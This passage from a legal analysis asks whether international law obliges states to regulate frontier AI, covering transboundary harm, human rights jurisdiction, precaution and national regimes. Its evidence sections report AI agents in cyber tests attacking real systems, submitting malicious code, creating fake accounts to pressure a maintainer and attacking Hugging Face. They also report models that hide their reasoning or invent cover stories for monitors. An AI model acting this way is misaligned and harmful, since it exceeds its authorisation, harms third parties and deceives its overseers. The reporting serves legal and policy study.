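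The general duty would avoid this problem, but the exposed state would then face the disagreements about cyberspace. Under the 2021 experts' report, the host state would have to respond once it knew of the attack or received notice, which may be too late if a blackout kills people within hours. Coco and Dias would also count what the state should have known, so an earlier warning that the agents could attack power grids might be enough to trigger the duty.

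A loss of control raises different problems. Suppose a model under test copies itself to computers abroad and damages systems there without being told to. Nobody has used the host state's territory for an act against another state, so the wording of *Corfu Channel* fits poorly. *Trail Smelter* fits better, because the damage to American farms was only a by-product of smelting.

The 2001 articles were also meant for lawful activities that may go wrong, such as operating a dam that could burst. A model that escapes its developer's control resembles the dam more than the stockpile, because the danger arises from the activity itself. The doubt about a physical link remains if the harm spreads only through networks. Even if the host state could not have foreseen the escape, it could have known about the risk, and Oyarzábal argues that a state's technological capability raises the standard of what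 it ought to know.

The harm in the last example is purely economic. Cheap AI services from abroad put half a million call-centre staff out of work in a country that depends on the industry. The loss is severe and foreseeable, and it may be easier to trace to AI than the pandemic would be. Yet the country has no general right to keep its foreign customers. The Commission deliberately left such effects out of its articles, and the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators refused to compensate businesses whose customers had become poorer.

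The answer would change if AI agents had broken into the country's payment system, since the economic loss would then follow from an intrusion, as in the blackout. Without an intrusion or something similar, the duty between states does not seem to cover the case. This barely weakens the wider argument, because catastrophic risk concerns mass death and the collapse of vital systems, and losing an export industry usually involves neither.

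### Duties owed to people abroad

Human rights law avoids the dispute about the environment because a state's duty to protect life does not depend on whether the threat is a flood, a gunman or a computer program. But human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and someone in Nairobi is not obviously within the jurisdiction of the United States.

The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, says in paragraph 22 that a state must ensure that activities in its territory, including those of companies, are consistent with the right to life if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. That could cover a frontier developer's activities. The impact may be hard to call "direct" if the deaths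 also depend on a terrorist's decision to use the model, but this is less of a problem if the model causes the harm without anyone's instructions.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had reached a similar position in 2017, in advisory opinion OC-23/17. Colombia had asked about the duties of states whose large construction projects might damage the Caribbean. The Court replied that people abroad are within a state's jurisdiction if an activity in its territory causes a violation of their rights and the state has effective control over that activity. The state does not need to control the victims or the place where they live. The opinion concerned environmental damage, but its reasoning depends on control over the activity, so it could apply equally to a data centre.

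The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024). Six young people in Portugal had complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other states. The Court found that the applicants were within Portugal's jurisdiction but not within the other states'. It recognises jurisdiction abroad mainly where a state controls foreign territory or has power over a person there, and the effects of emissions did not qualify. The complaint against Portugal failed too, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

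The European judges feared that a wider test would have no limit, since a state's emissions affect people everywhere. The same objection applies to AI, because a dangerous model could also affect people everywhere. The objection is somewhat weaker for AI, since only a few states host frontier developers and each can regulate a handful of identifiable companies. But the judges were worried mainly about how many people each state would owe duties to, and that number is just as large for AI.

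These differences matter because each treaty binds different states. France and the United Kingdom are parties to the European Convention, so a Kenyan could expect little from that treaty if the developer were in Paris or London. The United States has not ratified the American Convention. It has ratified the Covenant, but has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Human rights treaties therefore offer the least protection against the two countries that do most frontier AI development. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have also invested in frontier AI, have not joined the Covenant.

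The trend among human rights bodies may still favour people exposed to harm. Oyarzábal told the Commission that these bodies increasingly hold that states must regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad. He left open whether this is a separate duty of due diligence or falls under the rules on assisting another's breach. General comments do not bind states, so one is unlikely to persuade a state that rejects the trend.

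### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues make the most direct argument that international law already obliges states to act on extinction risk from AI. It has six steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but experts generally agree that the probability is above zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm could be grave and irreversible.
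3. This is a general principle of international law, and it now covers any existential risk, whether or not the risk is environmental.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, as well as to refrain from killing them.
5. Read together with the precautionary principle, that obligation includes threats of unknown probability.
6. States must therefore regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction.

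Step 4 is well established, and human rights bodies apply it to threats from private people. Step 5 is plausible if the earlier steps hold, since a duty to protect life would be much less useful if a state could ignore every danger scientists had not yet measured. Step 6 would require some action, but it does not settle how strict the regulation must be.

The jurisdiction problem is less damaging when the risk is extinction, because extinction would kill the host state's own residents, whom the state undoubtedly owes protection. The state would have to control its developers to protect its residents, and people abroad would benefit. But they would not necessarily have a claim of their own, and the reasoning fails for a catastrophe that mostly spares the host state, such as a blackout on another continent.

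Step 3 is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal contours of the precautionary principle, which is most familiar from environmental law and the regulation of harmful technologies. Calling it a general principle that covers every existential risk assumes much of what an exposed state has to prove about AI. Nuclear weapons are an awkward counterexample because they could plausibly destroy civilisation, yet the states that possess them have not accepted that precaution alone obliges them to give the weapons up or submit them to foreign scrutiny.

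The argument might work even if precaution is not a general principle of law. General Comment 36 already extends the right to life to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can breach its duty even if nobody dies. A lawyer who relied on that passage would still have to show that a catastrophe from frontier AI is reasonably foreseeable, which takes more than a probability above zero.

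## When a risk is serious enough to create a duty

Claim 3 is that frontier AI is dangerous enough to put states under a duty now, before any catastrophe has happened. Almost everything people do carries some risk for foreigners, and no state could guard against all of it. International law therefore imposes a duty only when the risk passes a threshold, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

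### Likelihood and severity

The most detailed definition is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), which cover only harm through "physical consequences". Under Article 2, a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm" includes a high probability of significant harm and also a low probability of disastrous harm.

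"Significant" is a modest standard. The Commission explained in its commentary that the harm must be more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial", as long as it has a real and measurable effect on something like health, farming or industry. The Commission excluded very small chances of merely significant harm so that the duty would not cover "virtually any activity". It included small chances of disaster to cover what it called ultrahazardous activities, where accidents are rare but grave.

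The International Court of Justice applied much the same test to environmental harm in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), taking the test from a 2024 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The court held that the duty can arise before any harm has occurred, and that states must consider the long-term risks that current activities may pose. If this test governs AI, a government cannot wait until a model goes on sale to act when the danger is foreseeable during training.

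The four activities below are invented, and so are all the numbers. "Average harm" is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size.

| Activity | Chance of harm | Harm abroad if it happens | Average harm | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter with no filters | 99 in 100 | $50 million of crops | $49.5 million | Yes |
| Smelter with good filters | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million of crops | $50,000 | No |
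| Frontier model | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million deaths | 10,000 deaths | Yes |
| Office chatbot | 1 in 10 billion | 10 million deaths | 0.001 deaths | Probably not |

The unfiltered smelter is over the threshold because its damage is nearly certain, and the frontier model is over it because the damage would be so great. Comparing their average losses requires putting a dollar value on a life. The smelter's crop damage would be the larger average loss only if the host state valued a foreign life at less than $4,950. US regulators value an American life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

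The legal test is less precise than this arithmetic. The Court called the combined assessment of risk and harm one factor among others, and neither the Court nor the Commission set a minimum probability for a possible disaster to count. Nuclear safety offers some guidance. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have set a target for existing reactors: less than about one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Governments regulate reactors closely even at that level of risk, though most such accidents would kill far fewer than ten million people.

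### What a state ought to have known

The Commission defined risk objectively, by what a "properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known at the time. A state is not at fault merely because harm followed if no such observer could have seen the danger. But where an informed observer would have seen it, the government cannot excuse itself by saying that it never realised the activity was dangerous, or that it or the company underestimated the risk.

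According to the commentary, a state must also take appropriate steps to identify risky activities, and this obligation continues after an activity has begun. The Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. Similarly, a developer might publish a model that seems safe, and six months later researchers might find a cheap way to remove its safeguards. The host state would then have to deal with the risk, even though nobody could recall the copies.

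The Commission argued for years over how much knowledge to require. Pemmaraju (2023), who helped settle the dispute as special rapporteur, recounts it in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. In 1989 his predecessor, Julio Barbosa, proposed that a state should be accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the risk. Barbosa had in mind developing countries where foreign companies ran dangerous plants, as in Bhopal, India, where gas from a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in 1984. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless the evidence showed otherwise, but many developing countries objected to that too, and the final articles contain neither clause.

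The Bhopal problem could recur with AI if a foreign developer trained a model in a country whose government had no specialists able to assess it. In 2025, the International Court of Justice held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need, but that a state without the capacity to obtain it and act on it may not be at fault. The United States, China and the United Kingdom could hardly claim to lack that capacity.

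### The evidence on frontier AI

Every estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgement, because there is no record of past ones from which to calculate it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median specialist answered 12 per cent and the median superforecaster 2.1 per cent.

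Even the lower figure, 2.1 per cent, seems high enough to create a duty. It covers all AI for the rest of the century, so one developer's share in a single year would be much smaller. As a crude illustration, spreading the risk evenly over 75 years and ten developers gives each developer about a 1 in 35,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. The expected harm is then more than 20,000 deaths per developer per year.

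These forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT, and later estimates are no closer together. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton, has dismissed the danger altogether. Druzin and colleagues note that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely.

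The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises the science on AI risks. Its second edition, published in February 2026, describes wide disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI. It found that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the abilities this would require, but not enough to make it possible. The report was more definite about biological weapons. Several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that a model would help a novice make such a weapon.

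The findings on control have quickly become outdated. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, noticed unusual data transfers from its own research systems. AISI had run the same cybersecurity exercise 122 times, with AI agents based on several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

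Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

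The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards, so these figures do not measure how often the public product would misbehave. The follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is more worrying. It re-created the exercise in simulation, and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

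An attack on one software project is far less serious than mass death, but it matters for estimating the likelihood of catastrophe because it resembles, on a small scale, the loss of control that people fear. In another incident that month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) also reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources said these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in tests, and some reportedly hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI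 replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company.

Outsiders cannot check anonymous accounts like these, and the most frightened employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. But employees have seen models that no outside expert has tested. A government that read the article would at least have reason to ask the companies for their test results.

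Taken together, the evidence seems to put frontier AI over the Article 2 threshold. None of it shows that a catastrophe is probable, but the articles do not require that. A host state could still side with LeCun, but it would have to argue that a properly informed observer in late 2026 would consider the chance of disaster negligible. That is hard to argue when both the developers of the models and the officials testing them report failures of control.

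### What governments already know

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the United Kingdom cannot say that it was unaware of AISI's findings on how these models behave. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had tested the new model before its public release, with its cyber safeguards off. This knowledge matters most for developers that the United Kingdom hosts, such as Google DeepMind in London.

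The institute itself ran the agents in the July incident. If the malicious code had shut down computers in a foreign hospital, the injured state could have attributed the testing to the United Kingdom without showing that the British government had failed to supervise a company.

The United States hosts Anthropic and OpenAI and has its own information about the risks of their models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had Anthropic restrict access to two models over concerns about their cyber capabilities. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow time to assess it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face attack. American officials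 therefore know about the danger of cyberattacks, but an exposed state would have to establish separately that they know of a comparable danger from engineered viruses.

The White House also has an unpublished framework for evaluating frontier models, so an exposed state cannot see which dangers the Americans test for. That state could ask a court to accept circumstantial evidence more freely, as in *Corfu Channel*.

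If learning of a risk through testing creates a duty, a cautious official might prefer not to test. The obligation to identify risky activities removes most of that incentive, because a government without a testing institute would still be responsible for what it ought to have known. AISI's published reports also make it harder for any government to claim that it had no warning.

### The precautionary principle

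A host state could also argue that, because experts disagree, it should wait until the science is clearer. The *precautionary principle* is meant to rule this out. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

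Governments have never agreed on whether precaution is binding law. In a World Trade Organization dispute over hormone-treated beef, the European Communities argued that it was part of customary law. The United States replied that it was an "approach" and not a principle, and in 1998 the appeal judges declined to decide the question. In 2011 a chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law.

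In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice called precaution an "approach or principle", without choosing between the two. It held that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in working out what their duty of prevention requires. It also agreed with the 2011 chamber that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues give precaution a much larger role, as a general principle covering every existential risk. But the smaller role may be enough for a state exposed to the risk. If the duty of prevention extends to AI, precaution applies as part of that duty, and the state does not have to prove that precaution is a separate rule.

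Critics, notably the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that the precautionary principle forbids everything. Regulation also carries risks, so a principle that bars risky steps would bar regulation too. Suppose a government delays a frontier model because someone might use it to make a virus. The same model might have helped researchers find a cancer drug two years earlier, and patients will die in the meantime. Precaution would then count against both releasing the model and delaying it.

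The objection succeeds against strong versions of the principle. In the 1982 World Charter for Nature, for example, the General Assembly declared that activities should not go ahead unless their possible harmful effects are fully understood. No new medicine or computer program could pass that test. The Rio version only rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for doing nothing, and it calls for measures that are worth their cost.

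The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the principle must be consistent, so a version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. In the cancer example, a rule strict enough to justify a two-year delay would also rule out the delay if the drug would have saved enough lives. A two-month delay for safety tests might meet this requirement, because far fewer people would die as a result and the tests would still catch some of the danger. The principle then gives an answer, though it depends on estimates that people will dispute.

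Another worry is that tiny probabilities will dominate every decision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future if humanity survives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then mean an average loss of 10,000 future lives, the same number as for the invented frontier model in the table. People could demand regulation of any software, even a spreadsheet program, by imagining a way for it to cause extinction.

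The requirement of "plausible indications" excludes most risks that rest only on an imagined story. The law also gives little support for counting people who may never be born. The Court wrote of protecting the climate for future generations, but it did not multiply their number by a probability. A risk that is merely above zero should therefore not be enough to create a duty. The argument for a duty over frontier AI is better without Bostrom's number, because the expected harm is already large when calculated from deaths among people alive today and the superforecasters' estimate.

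### Why climate was the easier case

The judges had much stronger scientific evidence on climate change in 2025 than any court would have on AI. They treated reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the best available science on the causes and effects of warming. The IPCC has published six rounds of assessments since 1990. Government delegates approve the main summaries line by line, which makes it hard for a state to dispute those findings in court later.

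AI now has a body with a similar purpose, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has produced a *Preliminary Report* but has not had time to build the same authority. Bengio's group has published more, but it decides what its report contains, and governments do not approve the text. Climate scientists can also measure the warming that has already happened, while AI researchers have to infer the risk of a catastrophe from small failures and from models that will soon be out of date.

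The Court held that due diligence becomes more demanding where there is "generally recognized scientific evidence" that significant harm is highly probable. Exposed states cannot yet point to such evidence for AI catastrophe. They have to rely on the part of the threshold that covers a low probability of disaster, and on precaution to address the remaining doubt. A host state could still call a Turing Award winner to dispute the danger from AI, whereas denying the danger of climate change in 2025 would have meant contradicting reports that its own delegates had approved.

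## What due diligence asks of a state

If the duty of prevention covers AI at all, which lawyers still dispute, a host state breaches it only by taking too little care. Claim 5 is that current care falls short, and testing that claim requires some idea of how much care is enough. "Due diligence" is a loose phrase, but two texts make it harder for a government to define it as whatever it already does. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion goes through the elements of due diligence, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities add procedures such as permits and warnings. Both texts were written with pollution and dangerous industry in mind, so some of the elements fit frontier AI better than others.

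### How much care, and by whose measure

During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other ships for the Confederacy, which used them to attack Union merchant shipping. Britain was neutral, and the United States claimed compensation because Britain had let the ships leave. The International Law Commission (2001), in a draft of the commentary to its articles, quotes the definitions of due diligence that the two governments put to the arbitrators. Britain proposed the care that governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The United States wanted care in proportion to the importance of the matter and the power of the state. The arbitrators leaned towards the American definition and objected that Britain had overlooked a neutral's obligation to amend its laws if they were too weak.

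Other states might now use that argument against the United States. On the arbitrators' reasoning, a president could not excuse a lack of safety testing by saying that Congress had never required it by law. The award also helps with the problem left by the Swiss shooting-range case, in which a neighbour could demand no more care than a canton took for its own people. If the care a state owes depends on the size of the danger, a government that neglects its own people and its neighbours equally still breaches its duty to those neighbours.

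Later texts follow the American definition. The Commission wrote that "ultrahazardous" activities need much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement than ordinary ones. The Court's climate opinion adds that more capable states must do more, and that a state must do more as its capacity grows. A country that has just opened its first large data centre for a foreign developer would owe less than the United States, but it could not go for years without hiring someone able to inspect the centre, because the Court held that limited means do not justify "undue delay".

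### Laws, knowledge and current standards

A state must have a national system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make the system work. The Court held that the rules must cover both public and private operators. For frontier AI, that would mean a law obliging developers to test for dangerous capabilities, an agency whose staff can understand the results, and penalties large enough to deter a very rich company. The rules would also apply to a defence ministry that ran its own frontier model.

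Due diligence requires a state to regulate the company, though it need not run it, and a state can fail in this duty by regulating too weakly. In 1986, a fire at a warehouse near Basel belonging to the Swiss chemical company Sandoz sent toxic chemicals down the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence, because better regulation of the industry could have prevented the accident.

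Besides seeking out the science, states must share technical knowledge and raise their standards as that knowledge improves. A government would therefore need to have access to models before their release, as AISI has had, and to repeat its tests when researchers found a new way around a safeguard. Its testing rules could become inadequate within a year.

States are expected to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk. Suppose that three developers run filters that block requests for help with making a virus, at little cost, and a fourth does not. The host state would have difficulty explaining why it had not required the fourth to do the same. A filter is less useful for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove it, so the state might have to consider the risk before the developer published the model.

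"Current standards" are also relevant, including non-binding ones. Climate law can draw on decades of decisions by treaty conferences, but there is much less to draw on for AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable, but each company sets its own thresholds. These promises are weak evidence of what a state must require. They would be stronger evidence against a state that let a developer abandon its promise without asking why.

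If testers cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, precaution gives the host state a reason to require safeguards now rather than wait for proof.

### Permission and assessment

Under Article 6 of the 2001 articles, a hazardous activity needs the host state's prior authorisation. A major change to the activity needs new authorisation. If the operator breaks the terms, the state must act, ending the authorisation if necessary. States can choose what form the authorisation takes. For AI, it could be a licence to train or use any model above a certain level of capability, with a new decision required before the developer publishes the model for download or gives it unrestricted access to the internet.

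The state must base its decision on an assessment of possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. The company may write the assessment, but the Commission presumed that a designated authority would evaluate it and that the state would take responsibility for the authority's conclusions. So a developer's own safety report could serve as the assessment if someone in government had the time and skill to challenge it.

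In the climate opinion, the Court allowed states to assess emissions through general procedures but considered it important that they also assess particularly significant projects individually. An AI regulator could similarly study the risks of AI agents in general and then assess each frontier model separately. Assessing models only at release would be too late for some dangers, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI.

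Each state largely decides what its own assessments contain, which leaves room for poor ones. An exposed state would have to show that the host had not been diligent in making its assessment, which is difficult if the exposed state has never seen it.

### Telling the states at risk

The Court held that due diligence "sometimes" includes notifying and consulting other states. A state must do so when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to consult to work out suitable measures. Under Article 8 of the 2001 articles, the host state must send its assessment and the technical information behind it to the states likely to be affected, then wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity.

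This rule would be nearly unworkable if applied literally to AI. Almost every country is exposed to a pandemic or a large cyberattack, and six months is longer than the gap between many frontier releases. The Commission's commentary offers a partial solution by letting states exchange information that affects many of them through a competent international organisation. A host state could send a summary of each assessment to an international body and allow a few weeks for questions, with more time for a model that raised a new kind of danger.

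Consultation lets exposed states raise concerns but does not give them a veto. Article 10 lists what the two sides should weigh, including the degree of risk, the available precautions, the benefits to the host state, and the cost of prevention. The host state could therefore count medical research and economic growth in favour of a model. If Kenya wanted tests beyond those the United States already owed, its willingness to share the cost would strengthen the request. The two sides should also consider the standard that the complaining state applies to itself. China could hardly demand tests of American models that it did not require of comparable Chinese ones, but Kenya would not face that objection because it hosts no frontier developer.

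However, the host state must take appropriate precautions whatever the benefits. The balancing concerns which measures the states agree on. If the talks fail, the host may go ahead, but it must still take the other state's interests into account.

Under Article 11, an exposed state can request a notification, without waiting for the host to approach it, if it has reasonable grounds to think that an activity threatens it. It must document those grounds, and AISI's published findings on Mythos 5 would be good initial evidence. If the host still believed that it had nothing to notify, it would owe the other state a documented explanation, and then consultations if that state was dissatisfied. The host might have to suspend the activity for a reasonable period during those consultations.

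Article 14 allows the host state to withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security. The host must still co-operate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the possible harm. A government could withhold an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or instructions for defeating its safeguards. It would find it harder to justify hiding that the model might help someone attack hospitals.

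Emergencies call for faster notice. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the 28th, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Pemmaraju recalls that two conventions followed, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Article 17 of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) is more general, and says the host state must notify affected states of an emergency without delay and by the fastest means it has. The host state should also have contingency plans ready.

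If a model copied itself onto computers abroad, a warning within hours might let other countries disconnect the affected systems. A state would have a weak case for withholding that warning on grounds of secrecy. The Commission's commentary describes Article 14, the secrecy provision, as a narrow exception to three other duties to share information, and the duty to notify other states of an emergency is not one of them.

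### The American record

The federal government relies mainly on a voluntary framework for testing models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the June 2026 executive order behind the framework called for government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

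The June intervention helps the United States in one way, because the government recognised a danger and acted on it. It also means that officials cannot claim to have no power over developers. But export controls govern what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, so they are an awkward tool for supervising how a company trains a model or uses it internally. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that lawmakers were criticising the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". That criticism matters legally because the Court asked for a system, not just occasional interventions.

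Outsiders also cannot read the framework. When the White House announced that it was finished, officials would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued on 1 September for information about the framework, its legal basis and the participating companies. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says the administration set up the framework without legislation. Allen also says it covers only certain models whose developers do not release the code. If so, it omits models that anyone can download, which nobody can recall after a mistake.

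The government quickly produced 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) qualified the headline *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* with the words "very partly". On 30 October, officials withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that these included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and that officials cited three exemptions, including one for classified information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they refused to release the records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

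A freedom-of-information case is about what the American public may see, and officials may have described the framework to allied governments in private. But a government that was not briefed cannot tell what test result would stop a release. Article 14 could justify withholding the test questions, but it is much harder to see why all seven pages would be vital to national security.

The secrecy matters more if the exposed state has to prove its case. A paragraph in the Commission's draft commentary of June 2001 placed a heavier burden of proof on the host state, which would have had to show that it had met its obligations. The final commentary omits that paragraph, so an exposed state cannot count on the host having to prove its own diligence, even if a court readily accepts circumstantial evidence.

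Some American states have gone further than the federal government. A federal country is internationally responsible for its component states, so their laws count towards the care the United States takes. California's SB 53, in force since January, protects whistleblowers and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

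These laws are binding, and anyone abroad can read the published frameworks. But a developer mostly writes its own framework, and none of the duties described here requires it to wait for a permit. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter, based on the revenue figure Mowshowitz reported.

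### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union has the most developed legislation. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties also apply to American companies that sell their models in Europe.

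The Act leaves gaps in the protection of exposed states. It defines systemic risk by its effect on the European market, so a danger confined to other continents might not count. It also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a recent amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for the most capable models are in a separate part of the Act, so this delay matters less for catastrophic risk.

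China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can enforce these rules firmly, but the reviews concentrate on illegal and politically sensitive content. The 2023 measures also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public inside China. They would seem not to cover a company that released a dangerous model only to users abroad, even though the duty of prevention protects people in other countries.

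AISI gives Britain more independent knowledge of frontier models than most governments have, but Britain has no general AI law. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British bill.

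The proposal is good evidence of co-operation. The Court held in the climate opinion that states do not have to conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. However, it treated co-operation and prevention as separate duties, so talks about a compact would not excuse Britain from regulating the developers it already hosts. Kenya is not a member of the G20 and would be represented there only through the African Union.

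### The cryptography findings

Warnings can be selective, as a case from December 2026 shows. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

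The government had published its own warnings three days earlier. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but three federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, after which the companies and the government co-ordinated their statements.

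Britain received more information than the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States briefed the British cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use. Governments without a briefing had only the public notices, and the companies' statement names no algorithm. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods either.

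The United States has a good defence for not naming the algorithms. Doing so might have helped criminals and hostile governments find the weaknesses before anyone could replace the algorithms. Every country still received the most useful advice, to move quickly to post-quantum encryption. Under Article 14, a state with a security secret should do roughly the same.

Whether the United States owed a notice at all is also debatable. The companies did not create these weaknesses, which lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". Albania owed a warning about the mines in the Corfu Channel whether or not it had laid them, but those mines were in its own waters, while the weak algorithms are in use everywhere. The better argument for a duty is that an American company has built a model that can find such weaknesses, and the danger to foreign banks and hospitals would increase if someone stole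 it or another laboratory repeated the work.

If a duty did exist, the United States would need a reason for treating Britain differently from everyone else. Trust is one reason, since a briefing is more likely to leak as more governments receive it. But a central bank in Nairobi has to decide which systems to replace first, and a notice that names no algorithm is of limited help. The United States could have given trusted officials in more countries a confidential list of affected systems without explaining how to break them. The public does not know whether it did.

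### Whether the United States meets the standard

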